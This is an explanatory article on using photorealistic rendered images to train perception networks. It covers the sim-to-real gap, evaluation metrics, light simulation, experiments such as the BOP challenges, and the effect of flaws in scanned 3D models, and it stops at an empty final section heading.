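# Photorealistic rendering as training data for perception systems: how far rendering fidelity limits real-world performance

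## Rendered training images and the gap to real footage

Perception models are neural networks that turn camera images into information about a scene, such as which objects are in it and where, what each pixel shows, and how far away each surface is. Driver-assistance systems, drones and warehouse robots rely on them. Training a perception model takes thousands of images labeled with the correct answers, and developers increasingly get these from computer graphics. They build a virtual scene, render images of it and generate the labels with the same software. A network trained this way often does well on new renders but worse on real footage, a loss of performance called the sim-to-real gap. One obvious possible cause is that the renders do not look real enough. *Synthetic Data for Deep Learning* (Nikolenko, 2019), an early survey of the field, treated the need for realism as an open question,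 and researchers still disagree about it.

### From 3D model to labelled picture

A rendered training image might show a city street at noon, with a pedestrian half hidden behind a parked van. The van is a 3D model that an artist made or a developer bought from a library. A mesh of small triangles defines its shape, image textures supply its paint and lettering, and a few numbers set how rough or metallic each part is. A script places the van, pedestrian, buildings and road in one coordinate system, sets the sun's position and the sky's brightness, and puts a virtual camera at windscreen height. Each model also has a class code, such as one number for vehicles and another for people. The labels depend on this code, which isn't visible in the image.

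For every pixel, the renderer works out which surface is visible and what colour it has. Most games use rasterisation, which projects the scene's triangles onto the screen and approximates the lighting. Physically based rendering simulates how light travels and how materials reflect it by solving an equation for the light leaving each point on a surface. This usually takes much longer. Both methods produce raw frames that are cleaner than any photograph. A simulated camera can then add lens distortion, blur, exposure errors and sensor noise, and some developers then run the frame through a separate neural network that makes it look more like a real photograph.

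Labelling rendered images takes almost no extra work, because the software has to identify the surface behind each pixel before it can colour it. *CARLA2Real* (Pasios and Nikolaidis, 2025) lists the buffers that the game engine inside CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, produces along with each frame. Each buffer is an image of the same size as the frame that stores one property for every pixel: base colour, surface orientation, roughness, depth, or, in the "stencil" buffer, a class code. The depth buffer can be used directly as the label for distance estimation, and the stencil as the label for classifying pixels. The smallest rectangle around a pedestrian's pixels gives a bounding box for object detection.

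Labelling images by hand is slow. Rüter (2026), in *Training Deep Learning Models on Synthetic Images*, a doctoral thesis from the German Aerospace Center, reports that labelling every pixel of one real street image can take up to 60 to 90 minutes. Cityscapes, a widely used set of photographs from 50 cities, has 5,000 finely labelled images, which would take 5,000 to 7,500 hours to label at that rate. Hand-drawn labels are also often rough. Nikolenko shows examples from the standard COCO dataset in which dogs and people are outlined with crude polygons, and guesses that correcting all the outlines would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. 3D modelling is also mostly manual labour, but developers only have to do it once and can then render as many labelled images as they like. Rendering also provides labels that no person could draw, such as the exact distance of every pixel.

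The labels match the virtual scene exactly, but they may not follow the conventions that people used to label the real test images. Rüter had to merge some classes before comparing KITTI, a real driving dataset, with its synthetic counterpart, Virtual KITTI 2, because the two were labelled differently. A network that has learned to trace a tree branch by branch will lose points where a human annotator drew the tree as a single blob, and this loss is unrelated to rendering. Developers who add lens distortion to an image after rendering must also apply the same distortion to its labels.

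### Training and scoring

In supervised training, the network makes a prediction from an image, a loss function expresses the difference between the prediction and the label as a single number, and an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's millions of weights to reduce that number. After many thousands of rounds, the developer tests the network on images held back from training. If all of these images are rendered, neither the training nor the test measures performance on real footage. For example, if every rendered pedestrian has slightly sharper edges than the background, the network can learn to identify pedestrians by edge sharpness. A network that relies on this cue will score well on held-back renders but poorly on a real street.

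The usual scores all build on *intersection over union* (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a car is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels, the union is 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, and the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as correct at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as a false alarm and the car as missed.

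The standard score for object detection is *mean average precision* (mAP). Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that it finds. The detector assigns each box a confidence, and lowering the confidence cut-off admits more boxes, which raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test set contains four cars and the detector returns five boxes, which from most to least confident are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. It reaches recalls of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, and never finds the fourth car. The area is 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If average precision for pedestrians is 0.41, the mAP over the two classes is 0.55, which most papers write as 55.

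Some papers report mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 alone. Others, including Rüter's, follow the COCO benchmark and average over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. This average is lower for the same detector because the higher thresholds require more tightly placed boxes, so mAP figures from different papers may not be comparable.

The score for pixel labelling is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU). It divides each class's correctly labelled pixels by the sum of its correct, falsely added and missed pixels over the whole test set, then averages the results over the classes. If a test set has 1,000 pixels, 900 of road and 100 of pedestrian, and a network gets all the road right but labels half of the pedestrian as road, the IoU is 50/100 = 0.5 for the pedestrian and 900/950 = 0.95 for the road, so the mIoU is about 0.72. The share of pixels labelled correctly is 95%. The mIoU is a better measure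 because small classes weigh as much as large ones, but it is still an average, and 0.72 does not show that the network missed half of the pedestrian.

### Three quantities called the gap

Researchers who write about a domain gap, reality gap or sim-to-real gap do not all measure the same thing. In a hypothetical example, a detector trained on renders reaches an mAP of 80 on held-out renders and 55 on real footage from the streets where it is meant to work. The same network trained on real footage from those streets reaches 58 on the same real test, and the application requires 70.

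| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from synthetic to real test images | 80 − 55 | 25 points |
| Shortfall against a model trained on real images | 58 − 55 | 3 points |
| Shortfall against the requirement | 70 − 55 | 15 points |

The model trained on renders scores 15 points lower on real footage, and training on real photographs recovers only 3 of those points. The renders therefore look almost as good as photographs for training, even though the drop alone makes them look poor. The engineer who has to approve the system can use neither model, and better rendering is not obviously the remedy.

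Rüter presents the first two of these as competing definitions in the literature and chooses the drop. It needs no real training data, which is often lacking, and it involves only one trained model, so differences between two training runs cannot distort it. However, it ignores how hard the real images are, and it can make bad models look good. A detector that scores 45 on renders and 40 on real footage has a drop of only 5 points, though it is worse than the detector above on both. Rüter therefore always considers the drop together with the score on real images. The drop also depends on the synthetic test set. If fog and crowds are added to the test renders until the score on them falls from 80 to 65, the drop shrinks to 10 points, even though the score on real footage is unchanged.

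Measuring how far a model trained on rendered images falls short of one trained on real images accounts for the difficulty of the real test. However, the real training set is usually much smaller than the synthetic one, so the model trained on it may be weak, and the best training settings may differ between the two models. A small shortfall can therefore mean either that the renders are good or that the model trained on real images is poor.

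The requirement will rarely be stated as an mAP. Rüter contrasts target identification in military aviation, where a false alarm could be devastating, with search and rescue, where a miss could be fatal. The same mAP can suit one of these tasks and be useless for the other.

None of the three quantities isolates the effect of rendering, because detectors trained on photographs do not transfer perfectly either. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) treats the step from synthetic to real images as a particularly hard case of a general problem: detectors lose accuracy whenever weather, image quality or surroundings differ from those in training. Even large foundation models trained on very broad data lose performance in this way. In the invented example, the same network trained on photographs from another city, taken with another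 camera, might score 76 in that city and 52 on the streets in question. That drop of 24 points involves no rendering, and the detector trained on renders scores higher on those streets, at 55.

Renders can compete with real photographs when those photographs come from a different place than the test images. In one of the earlier experiments that Rüter reviews, a car detector trained on synthetic images did better on KITTI than the same detector trained on the photographs of Cityscapes. In another, on finding cars from a drone, the real training and test images came from different parts of the world, and a model trained only on synthetic images did slightly better than one trained on real images. These results don't show that renders can replace photographs from the same place as the test images. On KITTI, a detector trained on renders with deliberately wide random variation still did much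 worse than one trained on KITTI's own images. A drop on real data is therefore weak evidence against rendering until someone has measured how much a change of city or camera lowers performance on the same test.

### Appearance and content

The sim-to-real gap can be divided into two parts. The *appearance gap* comes from differences in light, material, texture, colour and noise. The *content gap* comes from differences in which objects the images show, how often they appear, how they are arranged and how varied they are. Pasios and Nikolaidis credit this division to NVIDIA. Rüter illustrates the content gap with houses and traffic. A virtual German suburb has lower buildings and probably fewer cars than New York, so training on it would prepare a perception system poorly for New York even if every frame looked like a photograph.

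Flaws in appearance can't always be separated from a lack of variety. If all the virtual cars are spotless, each may be a faultless image of a clean car, and the missing dirt can be called either a texture flaw or a lack of variety. Pasios and Nikolaidis define the appearance gap as the pixel-wise difference between simulated and real images, but this definition applies literally only when both images show the same scene, since otherwise their pixels don't correspond.

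A developer can therefore estimate the effect of appearance by building a digital twin, a synthetic copy of a particular real scene with the same objects in the same places. Most of the remaining drop in performance should then come from appearance. Rüter cites an experiment of this kind in which performance still fell after the content gap had been made as small as possible, so appearance matters in its own right, at least in that case. Its importance relative to content is harder to determine because the two effects are not necessarily additive. For example, a network trained on many kinds of car may well cope better with odd paint.

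### Which realism a network could need

*Three Varieties of Realism in Computer Graphics* (Ferwerda, 2003) proposes distinguishing three kinds of realism in images made for human viewers. An image has physical realism if it delivers the same light to the eye as the scene would. It has photo-realism if it produces the same visual response as the scene, even if the light differs. It has functional realism if it gives the viewer the same information for a task, as a plain assembly drawing does for someone putting a shelf together.

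Later authors describe photorealism in two ways. *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism* (2025) describes it as producing the same visual response as the actual scene. Ogawa and Narumi (2026), in *The Effect of Photorealism Consistency between the Virtual Hands and Environment*, use it to mean that the image is indistinguishable from a photograph. The photograph is the better standard for training data because the network, once deployed, receives only camera images. Here, photorealism means that a human viewer takes the image for a photograph.

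Because human vision is limited, an image can be photorealistic without being physically realistic. In *Path from Photorealism to Perceptual Realism*, Zhong built a display that showed copies of real objects. Untrained viewers could not tell the copy from the original in more than half of the trials, although the display did not have to reproduce the light exactly. How much photorealism matters to people also depends on what they are asked to judge. Ogawa and Narumi had 117 participants use virtual hands in virtual rooms, each drawn in a realistic, cartoon or sketch style. More photorealistic rooms gave participants a stronger sense of being there, but more photorealistic hands had no effect on their sense that the hands were their own.

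A network receives an image as an array of pixel values, so it can use differences that a person would not notice. Rüter describes a comparison in which a single measure of noise was enough to distinguish KITTI's photographs from Virtual KITTI's renders, because the renders contained almost no noise. A render can therefore pass for a photograph and still differ from one in a way that affects the network. A render that looks artificial may also be good training data if its flaws are in features that the network does not use. In principle, then, photorealism is neither sufficient nor necessary for good training data, though the two may still go together in practice.

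Physical realism would be enough if it were defined at the sensor rather than the eye. If a simulated camera produced the same pixel values as the real camera, no appearance gap could remain, though a content gap still could. This standard is very demanding and probably wasteful. A network does, however, need functional realism, with the network in place of the human viewer. This means that the cues that predict the label in the renders must also predict it in real footage. An image that is functionally realistic for a person may not be so for a network. A person can follow an assembly drawing because they already know what real shelves look like, but a network trained only on drawings has no such information.

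How much realism training images need depends on the task. In 2015 researchers pasted rendered chairs onto unrelated photographs to make about 22,000 pairs of frames, and trained a network on them to estimate optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two frames. The method worked even though no real scene looks like that. According to Nikolenko, researchers who later compared such datasets concluded that training for optical flow does not need realistic images, although imitating the real camera's flaws did help. Apparent motion is much the same whether the moving object is a chair or a car. But recognising pedestrians depends on what they look like, and Nikolenko warned that the conclusion may not hold for problems of that kind.

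## Simulating light and materials

Lighting is one of the most computationally demanding parts of a synthetic image to improve. A simple renderer can draw a cup on a table in a few seconds or less, while a renderer of the kind film studios use can take twelve minutes. Several research groups have directly measured how this extra computation affects real-world performance by training the same network on fast and slow renders of the same objects and testing it on real photographs.

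### The rendering equation

Physically based renderers solve the rendering equation, which the computer scientist James Kajiya published in 1986. It gives the light that leaves a surface point x in a direction ωₒ, for example towards the camera:

Lₒ(x, ωₒ) = Lₑ(x, ωₒ) + ∫ f(x, ωᵢ, ωₒ) Lᵢ(x, ωᵢ) cos θᵢ dωᵢ

- Lₒ is the outgoing light. If x is the surface behind a pixel, Lₒ sets the pixel's brightness. The renderer computes it separately for red, green and blue.
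- Lₑ is the light that the point emits itself. It is zero except on lamps, screens and other sources.
- The integral adds up the light arriving from every direction ωᵢ in the hemisphere above the surface.
- Lᵢ is the light arriving from direction ωᵢ.
- θᵢ is the angle between that direction and the perpendicular to the surface. Slanting light spreads over a larger area, so light arriving at 60° counts half as much as light from straight above.
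- f describes the material: how strongly it reflects light from ωᵢ towards ωₒ.

The renderer derives f from the 3D model's roughness and metallic settings. For a perfectly matte material, which cardboard comes close to being, f is constant. The surface looks equally bright from every side, and its surroundings affect it only through a broad average of the arriving light. For polished metal, f is close to zero except around the mirror direction, so each pixel shows whatever lies in one narrow direction, such as a window or a neighbouring object. A shiny object therefore can't look right unless its surroundings do too.

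The equation is hard to solve because the light arriving at x is the light leaving some other surface, which depends on the light arriving there, and so on. A white wall next to a red sofa looks slightly pink because some of the light reaching it has bounced off the sofa. Only very simple scenes have an exact solution, so every renderer approximates.

### Rasterisation and path tracing

Rasterisation avoids most of the problem of simulating light. Once the graphics card has found the surface behind each pixel, a short program called a shader adds up the light from a small number of lamps. Effects that involve a second surface need separate techniques. For shadows, the engine can render the scene from the lamp's position and check which surfaces the lamp reaches. For light that bounces between surfaces, it can add a constant or a precomputed value. *Photorealistic Image Synthesis for Object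 Instance Detection* (Hodaň, Vineet et al., 2019) points out that such approximations cause physically incorrect artefacts that are difficult to remove.

Path tracing estimates the integral by random sampling. The renderer sends a ray from the camera through a pixel to the first surface it meets, picks a random direction from there, follows the ray to the next surface, and continues until the path reaches a light source or the renderer cuts it off. At each bounce, it multiplies the path's contribution by f and the cosine, then divides by the probability of picking that direction. A single path gives a very rough estimate because it may hit or miss the lamp, but the average over many paths approaches the correct value. The same procedure produces shadows, reflections and the pink tint on the wall.

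The remaining error appears as grain, which shrinks slowly as the renderer traces more paths. Suppose the brightness estimates from single paths through a pixel scatter around the true value with standard deviation σ. The sum of N independent estimates has variance Nσ², so their average has variance Nσ²/N² = σ²/N and standard deviation σ/√N. If σ is 0.4 on a scale where white is 1, the error is 0.1 with 16 paths, 0.05 with 64 and 0.025 with 256. Halving the noise takes four times as many paths, and therefore about four times the rendering time.

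The starting value σ depends on the scene. In an evenly lit room full of matte surfaces, most paths carry similar amounts of light, and a few dozen paths may be enough. When the light comes through a small window or reflects off chrome, most paths carry almost no light and a few carry a great deal, so the same number of paths leaves the image full of bright specks.

### High-quality renders, low-quality renders and render-and-paste

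Hodaň and colleagues tested whether this computation helps a detector, using real test images from two collections. LineMod-Occluded shows eight small objects that partly hide one another, and Rutgers APC shows 14 products, mostly in cardboard, on a cluttered warehouse shelf.

For training, they placed 3D models of these objects in six virtual scenes. Five were furnished rooms, and the sixth contained a model of a shelf from a warehouse robotics contest, with textures and materials matched to reference photographs. A physics simulation dropped the objects onto tables, chairs and shelves. A path tracer then rendered each view at three quality settings, averaging 15, 120 and 720 seconds per image. A cluster of 400 machines could render 2.3 million low-quality images or 48,000 high-quality images a day. The baseline, render-and-paste, used a rasteriser to draw the same objects in the same poses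 on top of unrelated indoor photographs, at about 3 seconds per image.

The detector was Faster R-CNN with either an Inception-ResNet-v2 or a ResNet-101 backbone. Both backbones were pretrained on COCO photographs, so neither learned from renders alone. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.75.

| Test set and backbone | High quality | Low quality | High quality, other scene | Render-and-paste |
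|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineMod-Occluded, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 55.9 | 49.8 | – | 44.7 |
| LineMod-Occluded, ResNet-101 | 49.9 | 44.6 | – | 45.1 |
| Rutgers APC, Inception-ResNet-v2 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 58.7 | 48.0 |
| Rutgers APC, ResNet-101 | 68.4 | 65.1 | 51.6 | 52.7 |

With Inception-ResNet-v2, high-quality renders outperformed render-and-paste by 11 points on the first test set and by 24 on the second. The gap may not be due to lighting alone, because the render-and-paste objects also float in front of an unrelated photograph instead of resting on a surface.

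The column for the other scene gives the scores when Hodaň and colleagues rendered the warehouse products at the same high quality but in one of the furnished rooms. The score with Inception-ResNet-v2 fell from 71.9 to 58.7. With ResNet-101 it fell from 68.4 to 51.6, slightly below render-and-paste, so twelve minutes of light simulation per image gave no improvement over a three-second paste when the products were in the wrong place. The drops of 13 and 17 points aren't purely an effect of content, because the shelf scene also resembled the test photographs in its lighting, and Hodaň and colleagues list illumination among the differences between the two set-ups.

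The first two columns give the fairest test of rendering quality because their objects, scenes and cameras are identical. On LineMod-Occluded, 48 times the rendering time added 6.1 points with one backbone and 5.3 with the other. On Rutgers APC, it lowered the score by 1.0 point with Inception-ResNet-v2. Hodaň and colleagues attribute this to the shelf scene, which has mostly matte materials and no outdoor light, so even the 15-second renders were fairly clean. One would expect this if σ is small. But ResNet-101 gained 3.3 points from high-quality rendering on the same shelf, which their explanation does not cover. The scores have no error bars, so either difference on Rutgers APC could be due to chance.

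Both settings used the same path tracer, so this comparison mostly measures how much grain harms a network's performance. It can't show how much performance drops when the renderer leaves out indirect light altogether.

### Changing only the shading

Schlachter, DeFanti and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Photo Realism for Domain Adaptation from Synthetic Data*, came closer to answering that question. They started from NORB, a set of greyscale photographs of toys on a turntable, with known camera positions, turntable angles and lighting. The toys have a uniform coat of matte paint. Schlachter and colleagues scanned 25 of them in 3D and recreated 4,050 photographs synthetically, with each toy in the same place and pose. They then rendered these scenes in several ways, trained the same small classifier on each version and tested it on real photographs. Guessing would give 20% accuracy.

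| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|
| Surface colour only, no shading | 53.3% |
| Smooth shading, no shadows | 53.1% |
| Smooth shading, approximate soft shadows | 60.9% |
| One directional light, hard shadows | 66.5% |
| Full light simulation, 1 sample per pixel | 64.4% |
| Full light simulation, 4 samples per pixel | 73.1% |
| Full light simulation, 128 samples per pixel | 74.7% |
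| Real photographs | 95.0% |

Shading without shadows did not help. Shadows helped a great deal, even crude ones made by darkening each point according to how much nearby geometry surrounds it. A rasteriser can produce everything in the first four rows with little computation. Full light simulation scored 8 points higher than hard shadows, but part of this gain may come from a better match to the lamps in the original photographs, since the hard-shadow version used a single directional light.

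In the three rows for full light simulation, extra samples improve accuracy much less beyond the first 4. Going from 1 to 4 samples halves the noise, and accuracy rose by almost 9 points. Going from 4 to 128 reduces the noise by a further factor of √32, or about 5.7, but accuracy rose by only 1.6 points for 32 times the computation. A denoising network, which takes milliseconds per image, raised accuracy with the single-sample renders to 71.5%. Schlachter and colleagues also shrank their renders before training, which averages neighbouring pixels and removes some noise, so larger training images might need more samples.

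A gap of 20 points still separates the best renders from real photographs, even though the objects, poses and viewpoints were matched as closely as a 3D scanner allows. The renders had little noise left, so more samples could not have closed the gap. It must have other causes, such as the material settings, the model of the lamps, errors in the scans or the camera.

### The BOP Challenge

BOP is a series of public competitions, held since 2017, in estimating the position and orientation, or pose, of known objects in real images. A robot arm needs this information to pick something up. The main score for most of that time has been average recall, the share of objects whose pose a method gets right, averaged over stricter and looser tolerances. Scores are given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

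In 2020 the organisers gave the entrants 50,000 path-traced images for each of seven datasets. Rendering them took much less computation than in the 2019 experiment. The organisers replaced the furnished rooms with an empty cube that had a random material on its walls and was lit from the ceiling and by one randomly placed lamp. The renderer traced only 50 rays per pixel and a denoiser cleaned up the result, so an image took 1 to 3 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer with a modern graphics card. The organisers varied roughness, shininess and metallic look at random instead of trying to reproduce the real materials, because the available object models were imperfect anyway.

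*BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization* (Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2020), the competition report, includes an experiment with the winning method, CosyPose, on the three datasets that also have real training photographs. CosyPose detects each object and then passes the detected region to separate networks that estimate its pose, so the two stages can train on different images.

| Images for the detector | Images for pose estimation | T-LESS | TUD-L | YCB-V |
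|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-traced and real | Path-traced and real | 72.8 | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Path-traced | Path-traced | 64.0 | 68.5 | 57.4 |
| Path-traced | Render-and-paste, second version | 60.0 | 58.9 | 58.5 |
| Render-and-paste, second version | Render-and-paste, second version | 45.3 | 42.4 | 25.7 |
| Render-and-paste, first version | Render-and-paste, first version | 6.1 | 49.5 | 26.5 |

The first version of render-and-paste showed the objects in the same poses as the path-traced images. Path tracing beat it by 36 points on average. The gap is largest on T-LESS, a dataset of industrial parts with no surface pattern, but lighting explains only part of the gap there. In the second version, the organisers covered the T-LESS models with random textures, used synthetic patterns for most backgrounds and made a million images instead of 50,000. The T-LESS score rose from 6.1 to 45.3, although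 the parts looked less like the real ones. The organisers suspect that the random textures forced the network to attend to shape. On the other two datasets, the second version did no better than the first.

Detection also depends more on realism than pose estimation does. When only the pose networks switched from path-traced images to the second version of render-and-paste, the scores fell by 4 and 10 points on two datasets and rose by 1 on the third. When the detector switched as well, they fell by a further 15, 17 and 33 points. This fits Nikolenko's warning that findings from optical flow may not carry over to recognition. Estimating the pose of an object that has already been found depends mostly on geometry, while finding it depends more on appearance.

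Hodaň and colleagues credit the gains to the combination of ray tracing, physically based materials and realistic surroundings. As in 2019, all of these changed at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A larger number of images can't explain the gains, since 50,000 path-traced images beat a million pasted ones.

Training on path-traced images alone still scored 15.8 points lower, on average over the three datasets, than training on path-traced and real images together. Two years later, the gap was about 6 points for GDRNPP, the best method that used only colour images, according to the figures in Sundermeyer, Hodaň and colleagues (2023), *BOP Challenge 2022 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation*. On T-LESS, GDRNPP scored a point higher when trained only on synthetic images. With a depth camera as well, the gap was 2.5 points. The synthetic images were the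 same ones that the organisers had released in 2020, so better rendering cannot explain the smaller gap. Sundermeyer and colleagues attribute that round's higher scores mostly to new network architectures and training schemes, and observe that the gap shrinks as methods become more accurate.

The gap between training with and without real images then stopped shrinking. In *BOP Challenge 2023 on Detection, Segmentation and Pose Estimation* (Hodan, Sundermeyer and colleagues, 2024), the leading method scored 85.6 over all seven datasets, and its synthetic-only version scored 84.4. The two versions score the same on the four datasets that have no real training images. On the other three, the difference averages 2.8 points, about the same as the year before. (One table in the paper lists the synthetic-only version as trained on real images too, but its name and the award it won identify it as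 synthetic-only.) For plain object detection, adding real images raised the best score from 76.9 to 79.8.

No later round has repeated this comparison. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition about objects that the networks had not seen in training. The organisers supplied over two million synthetic images of other objects, and nobody entered matched versions of a method trained with and without real images. In 2025 the competition added industrial datasets. The top method on BOP's leaderboard for objects seen in training has an average precision of 0.841, just ahead of the runner-up's 0.836. Its developers write in BOP's *IPT-Pose-Industrial* (2025) that they trained it exclusively on synthetic data, more than 500,000 images rendered in Blender. It also combines several camera views and takes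 over six minutes per image, so its success isn't due to the renders alone, and there is no version trained on photographs for comparison. The 2026 round moved on to finding objects from a verbal description, according to the organising workshop, R6D (2026).

### Reflective materials and complex illumination

The case for computationally intensive rendering is strongest for shiny surfaces. A 2016 experiment, which Hodaň and colleagues cited in 2019 as earlier evidence for photorealism, tested rendered images for estimating the direction a car is facing. The researchers added rendered cars to a set of real photographs and compared three kinds of render: simple materials under uniform light, realistic metallic paint under uniform light, and realistic paint under a directional lamp of random position, colour and strength. Realistic paint reduced the error, and the directional lamp reduced it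 further. The renders with simple materials harmed performance once they outnumbered the photographs, but the other two kinds did not. The change in lighting added variety as well as realism, so it is weaker evidence for light simulation than the change in paint.

The network had a median error of 18° on one set of photographs when it trained only on renders. The error was 16° when it trained on photographs from that set, and 29.5° when it trained on street photographs from a different set.

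Synscapes (2018), which introduced a synthetic street dataset, argues for realism in every step from materials to the camera sensor. The dataset contains 25,000 path-traced street scenes, and networks trained on them did better on the photographs of Cityscapes than networks trained on earlier synthetic street images. Path tracing plausibly helps here, because streets are full of car paint, glass and strong sunlight. But Synscapes also has a newly generated scene for every image, while game footage repeatedly shows the same places. Its results are therefore stronger evidence for careful image production in general than for simulating light transport in particular.

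Metal parts in factories are harder still. XYZ-IBD, one of the industrial datasets in the 2025 competition, consists of 15 metallic parts piled at random in bins (*BioDet*, 2025). The leading synthetic-only method scores 0.765 on it, against 0.923 and 0.833 on the other two. Reflections may explain the lower score, but so may the piling, because the parts hide one another. None of these experiments varied the material while holding the scene, objects and number of images fixed, so the link between shininess and the value of better rendering remains a well-motivated guess.

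The evidence is better on where extra light simulation is wasted. It adds little once shadows are right and visible grain is gone, particularly for matte objects in simple light. It also adds little to a network that only estimates the pose of an object another network has found, and it can't make up for a scene that looks nothing like the place where the system will work.

In their 2019 comparison, Hodaň and colleagues trained on the same number of images at each quality level, although one high-quality image took as long to render as 48 low-quality ones. With equal numbers of images, high quality improved results on LineMod-Occluded by 5 to 6 points. They did not test whether it would still have done better than 48 times as many low-quality images, or than spending the same computing time on new scenes, so the comparison does not show which option is best for a developer with a fixed budget.

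## Flaws in 3D object models

Even an exact simulation of light produces an inaccurate image if the object model has the wrong shape or surface. Errors in the 3D scans may explain part of the gap that remained in the toy experiment by Schlachter and colleagues. Repairing a scanned model takes hours of skilled manual work, so developers benefit from knowing which flaws they can leave unrepaired.

### How scanning produces flaws

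Most scanned models come from photogrammetry, which computes an object's shape from ordinary photographs. Someone photographs the object from many angles so that each part appears in several pictures. Software then finds distinctive points, such as the corner of a printed letter, and matches them across the pictures. This step yields a sparse cloud of 3D points and the camera's position for each photograph, as *Novel View Synthesis with Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes. A denser matching step fills in the rest of the surface. The software then joins the points into a mesh of triangles and projects the photographs onto it as a texture.

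*Exploring the Sim2Real Gap using Digital Twins* (Sudhakar, Hanzelka and colleagues, 2023) lists typical flaws in 3D object models, compiled with a team of professional 3D artists. Holes appear in the mesh where no photograph covered the surface, and on shiny, black or featureless areas, which offer few points to match. Mesh noise, a false roughness of the surface, comes from too few photographs or from dark and shiny materials. Newer neural methods also have difficulty reconstructing parts the camera cannot see. *NeuSurfEmb* (2024) reports reconstructions that missed cavities inside a can and the cone-shaped structures under an egg box.

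The other two flaws affect the texture. The texture blurs if the photographs are out of focus or the camera moved, and an error in the computed camera positions can make the same detail appear twice, slightly offset. Lighting gets baked in because the texture copies the shadows and highlights in the photographs, which stay in place when the renderer lights the model again. Photographing the object in soft, even light largely prevents this.

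### One flaw at a time

Sudhakar and colleagues studied these flaws with a digital twin of a table-top scene. They placed 16 household objects from YCB, a standard collection in robotics research, on a table lit by a ceiling light and two floor lamps. They took about 100 phone photographs of each object from 0.2 to 5 metres away. They also scanned the table and the room and recorded the light at the centre of the table. They then rendered 1,000 images per object to match the photographs. Artists had cleaned up the object models by hand.

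They then made 12 more versions of the synthetic dataset, each with one change. For each version, they averaged the results of ten training runs of a Faster R-CNN detector pretrained on COCO photographs. They used no augmentation, the random changes to colour, size or sharpness that developers usually apply to training images. This isolates the effect of each flaw, but training with augmentation might make some flaws less harmful. The scores are mAP averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The two right-hand columns show results on existing datasets of the same objects in other surroundings.

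| Training images | Matched photographs | YCB-In-the-Wild | YCB-Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean models | 81.9 | 67.2 | 37.8 |
| Exposure cut to 50% | 81.5 | 65.8 | 39.5 |
| Exposure cut to 10% | 81.1 | 66.4 | 38.2 |
| Holes, level 1 | 78.9 | 60.9 | 34.0 |
| Holes, level 2 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 30.7 |
| Holes, level 3 | 80.0 | 55.2 | 27.4 |
| Texture blur, level 1 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 37.4 |
| Texture blur, level 2 | 69.8 | 40.9 | 22.5 |
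| Texture blur, level 3 | 71.0 | 44.9 | 28.0 |
| "Baked" light | 72.9 | 62.7 | 33.6 |
| Mesh noise, level 1 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 35.7 |
| Mesh noise, level 2 | 69.2 | 33.7 | 24.0 |
| Mesh noise, level 3 | 65.7 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

A detector trained on real images scored 87.6 on the matched photographs, less than 6 points above the one trained on clean renders. Sudhakar and colleagues attribute the difference to how accurately the boxes fit, since people drew the boxes on the photographs and software computed those on the renders. The scores support this explanation, because at an IoU threshold of 0.5 the detector trained on clean renders reached 99.4, which means it found and named almost every object. In this simple scene, careful models and matched lighting made renders almost as good as photographs for training.

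A flaw's visibility to people is a poor predictor of how much it lowers performance. An image at a tenth of its proper exposure is obviously too dark, yet this lowered performance by less than a point, probably because the network normalises brightness internally. Holes are also conspicuous, but they lowered performance by at most 3 points on the matched photographs. The worst mesh noise lowered it by 16. Blur at level 2 lowered performance more than blur at level 3 on all three test sets, although on the matched photographs the difference is well within the variation between training runs.

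For the "baked" light result, Sudhakar and colleagues replaced the room's recorded lighting with harsh lighting from an unrelated place. They did not paint shadows into the textures, so the loss of 9 points measures a mismatch in lighting. Shadows that are part of a texture turn with the object and can conflict with the light around it, which may be more or less harmful than the mismatch they tested.

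### Confused objects and missed objects

The losses vary widely between objects, which the average scores don't show. The *Supplementary Materials* (2023) to the study give results for each object. Under the worst mesh noise, the score for the pitcher fell from 90.4 to 4.7, while the banana and the mustard bottle gained a few points. Three of the 16 objects, the pitcher, the tin of meat and the coffee, account for about three quarters of the total loss. With the "baked" light, the pudding box's score fell from 83.8 to 4.8, which accounts for more than half of the total loss.

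Some of these failures also vary greatly from run to run. The coffee averaged 36.5 under the worst mesh noise, with a standard deviation of 41.5, so training must have worked fairly well for it in some runs and hardly at all in others. A developer who trains only once could easily misjudge such a model.

Mesh noise mostly led the detector to confuse objects with one another. It often labelled the pitcher as coffee, which has a similar shape and colour. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the prediction suggest that this happened because the detector no longer relied on the pitcher's handle. The handle mattered most after training on clean models, but only the top mattered after training on the noisiest meshes. The changed lighting also caused confusion, with the detector labelling 98% of the pudding boxes as gelatin. Texture blur more often caused the detector to miss objects altogether.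 Averaged over the three levels of blur, it missed about a quarter of the cracker boxes and 29% of the meat tins.

Some flaws improved the results for particular objects. The banana's score rose from 77.0 to 82.8 under the worst texture blur, and the bleach bottle's rose from 67.8 to 74.5 at half exposure. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that flaws can act like data augmentation. They also trained on an equal mixture of clean and noisy models, which brought the matched score back to about 82, no worse than clean models alone. On the other two datasets, the mixture scored about 2 to 4 points lower than clean models. Noisy models therefore seem to hurt performance most when the network has no clean ones to learn from, but using a mixture saves little work because someone still has to make the clean models.

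### The cost of repairs

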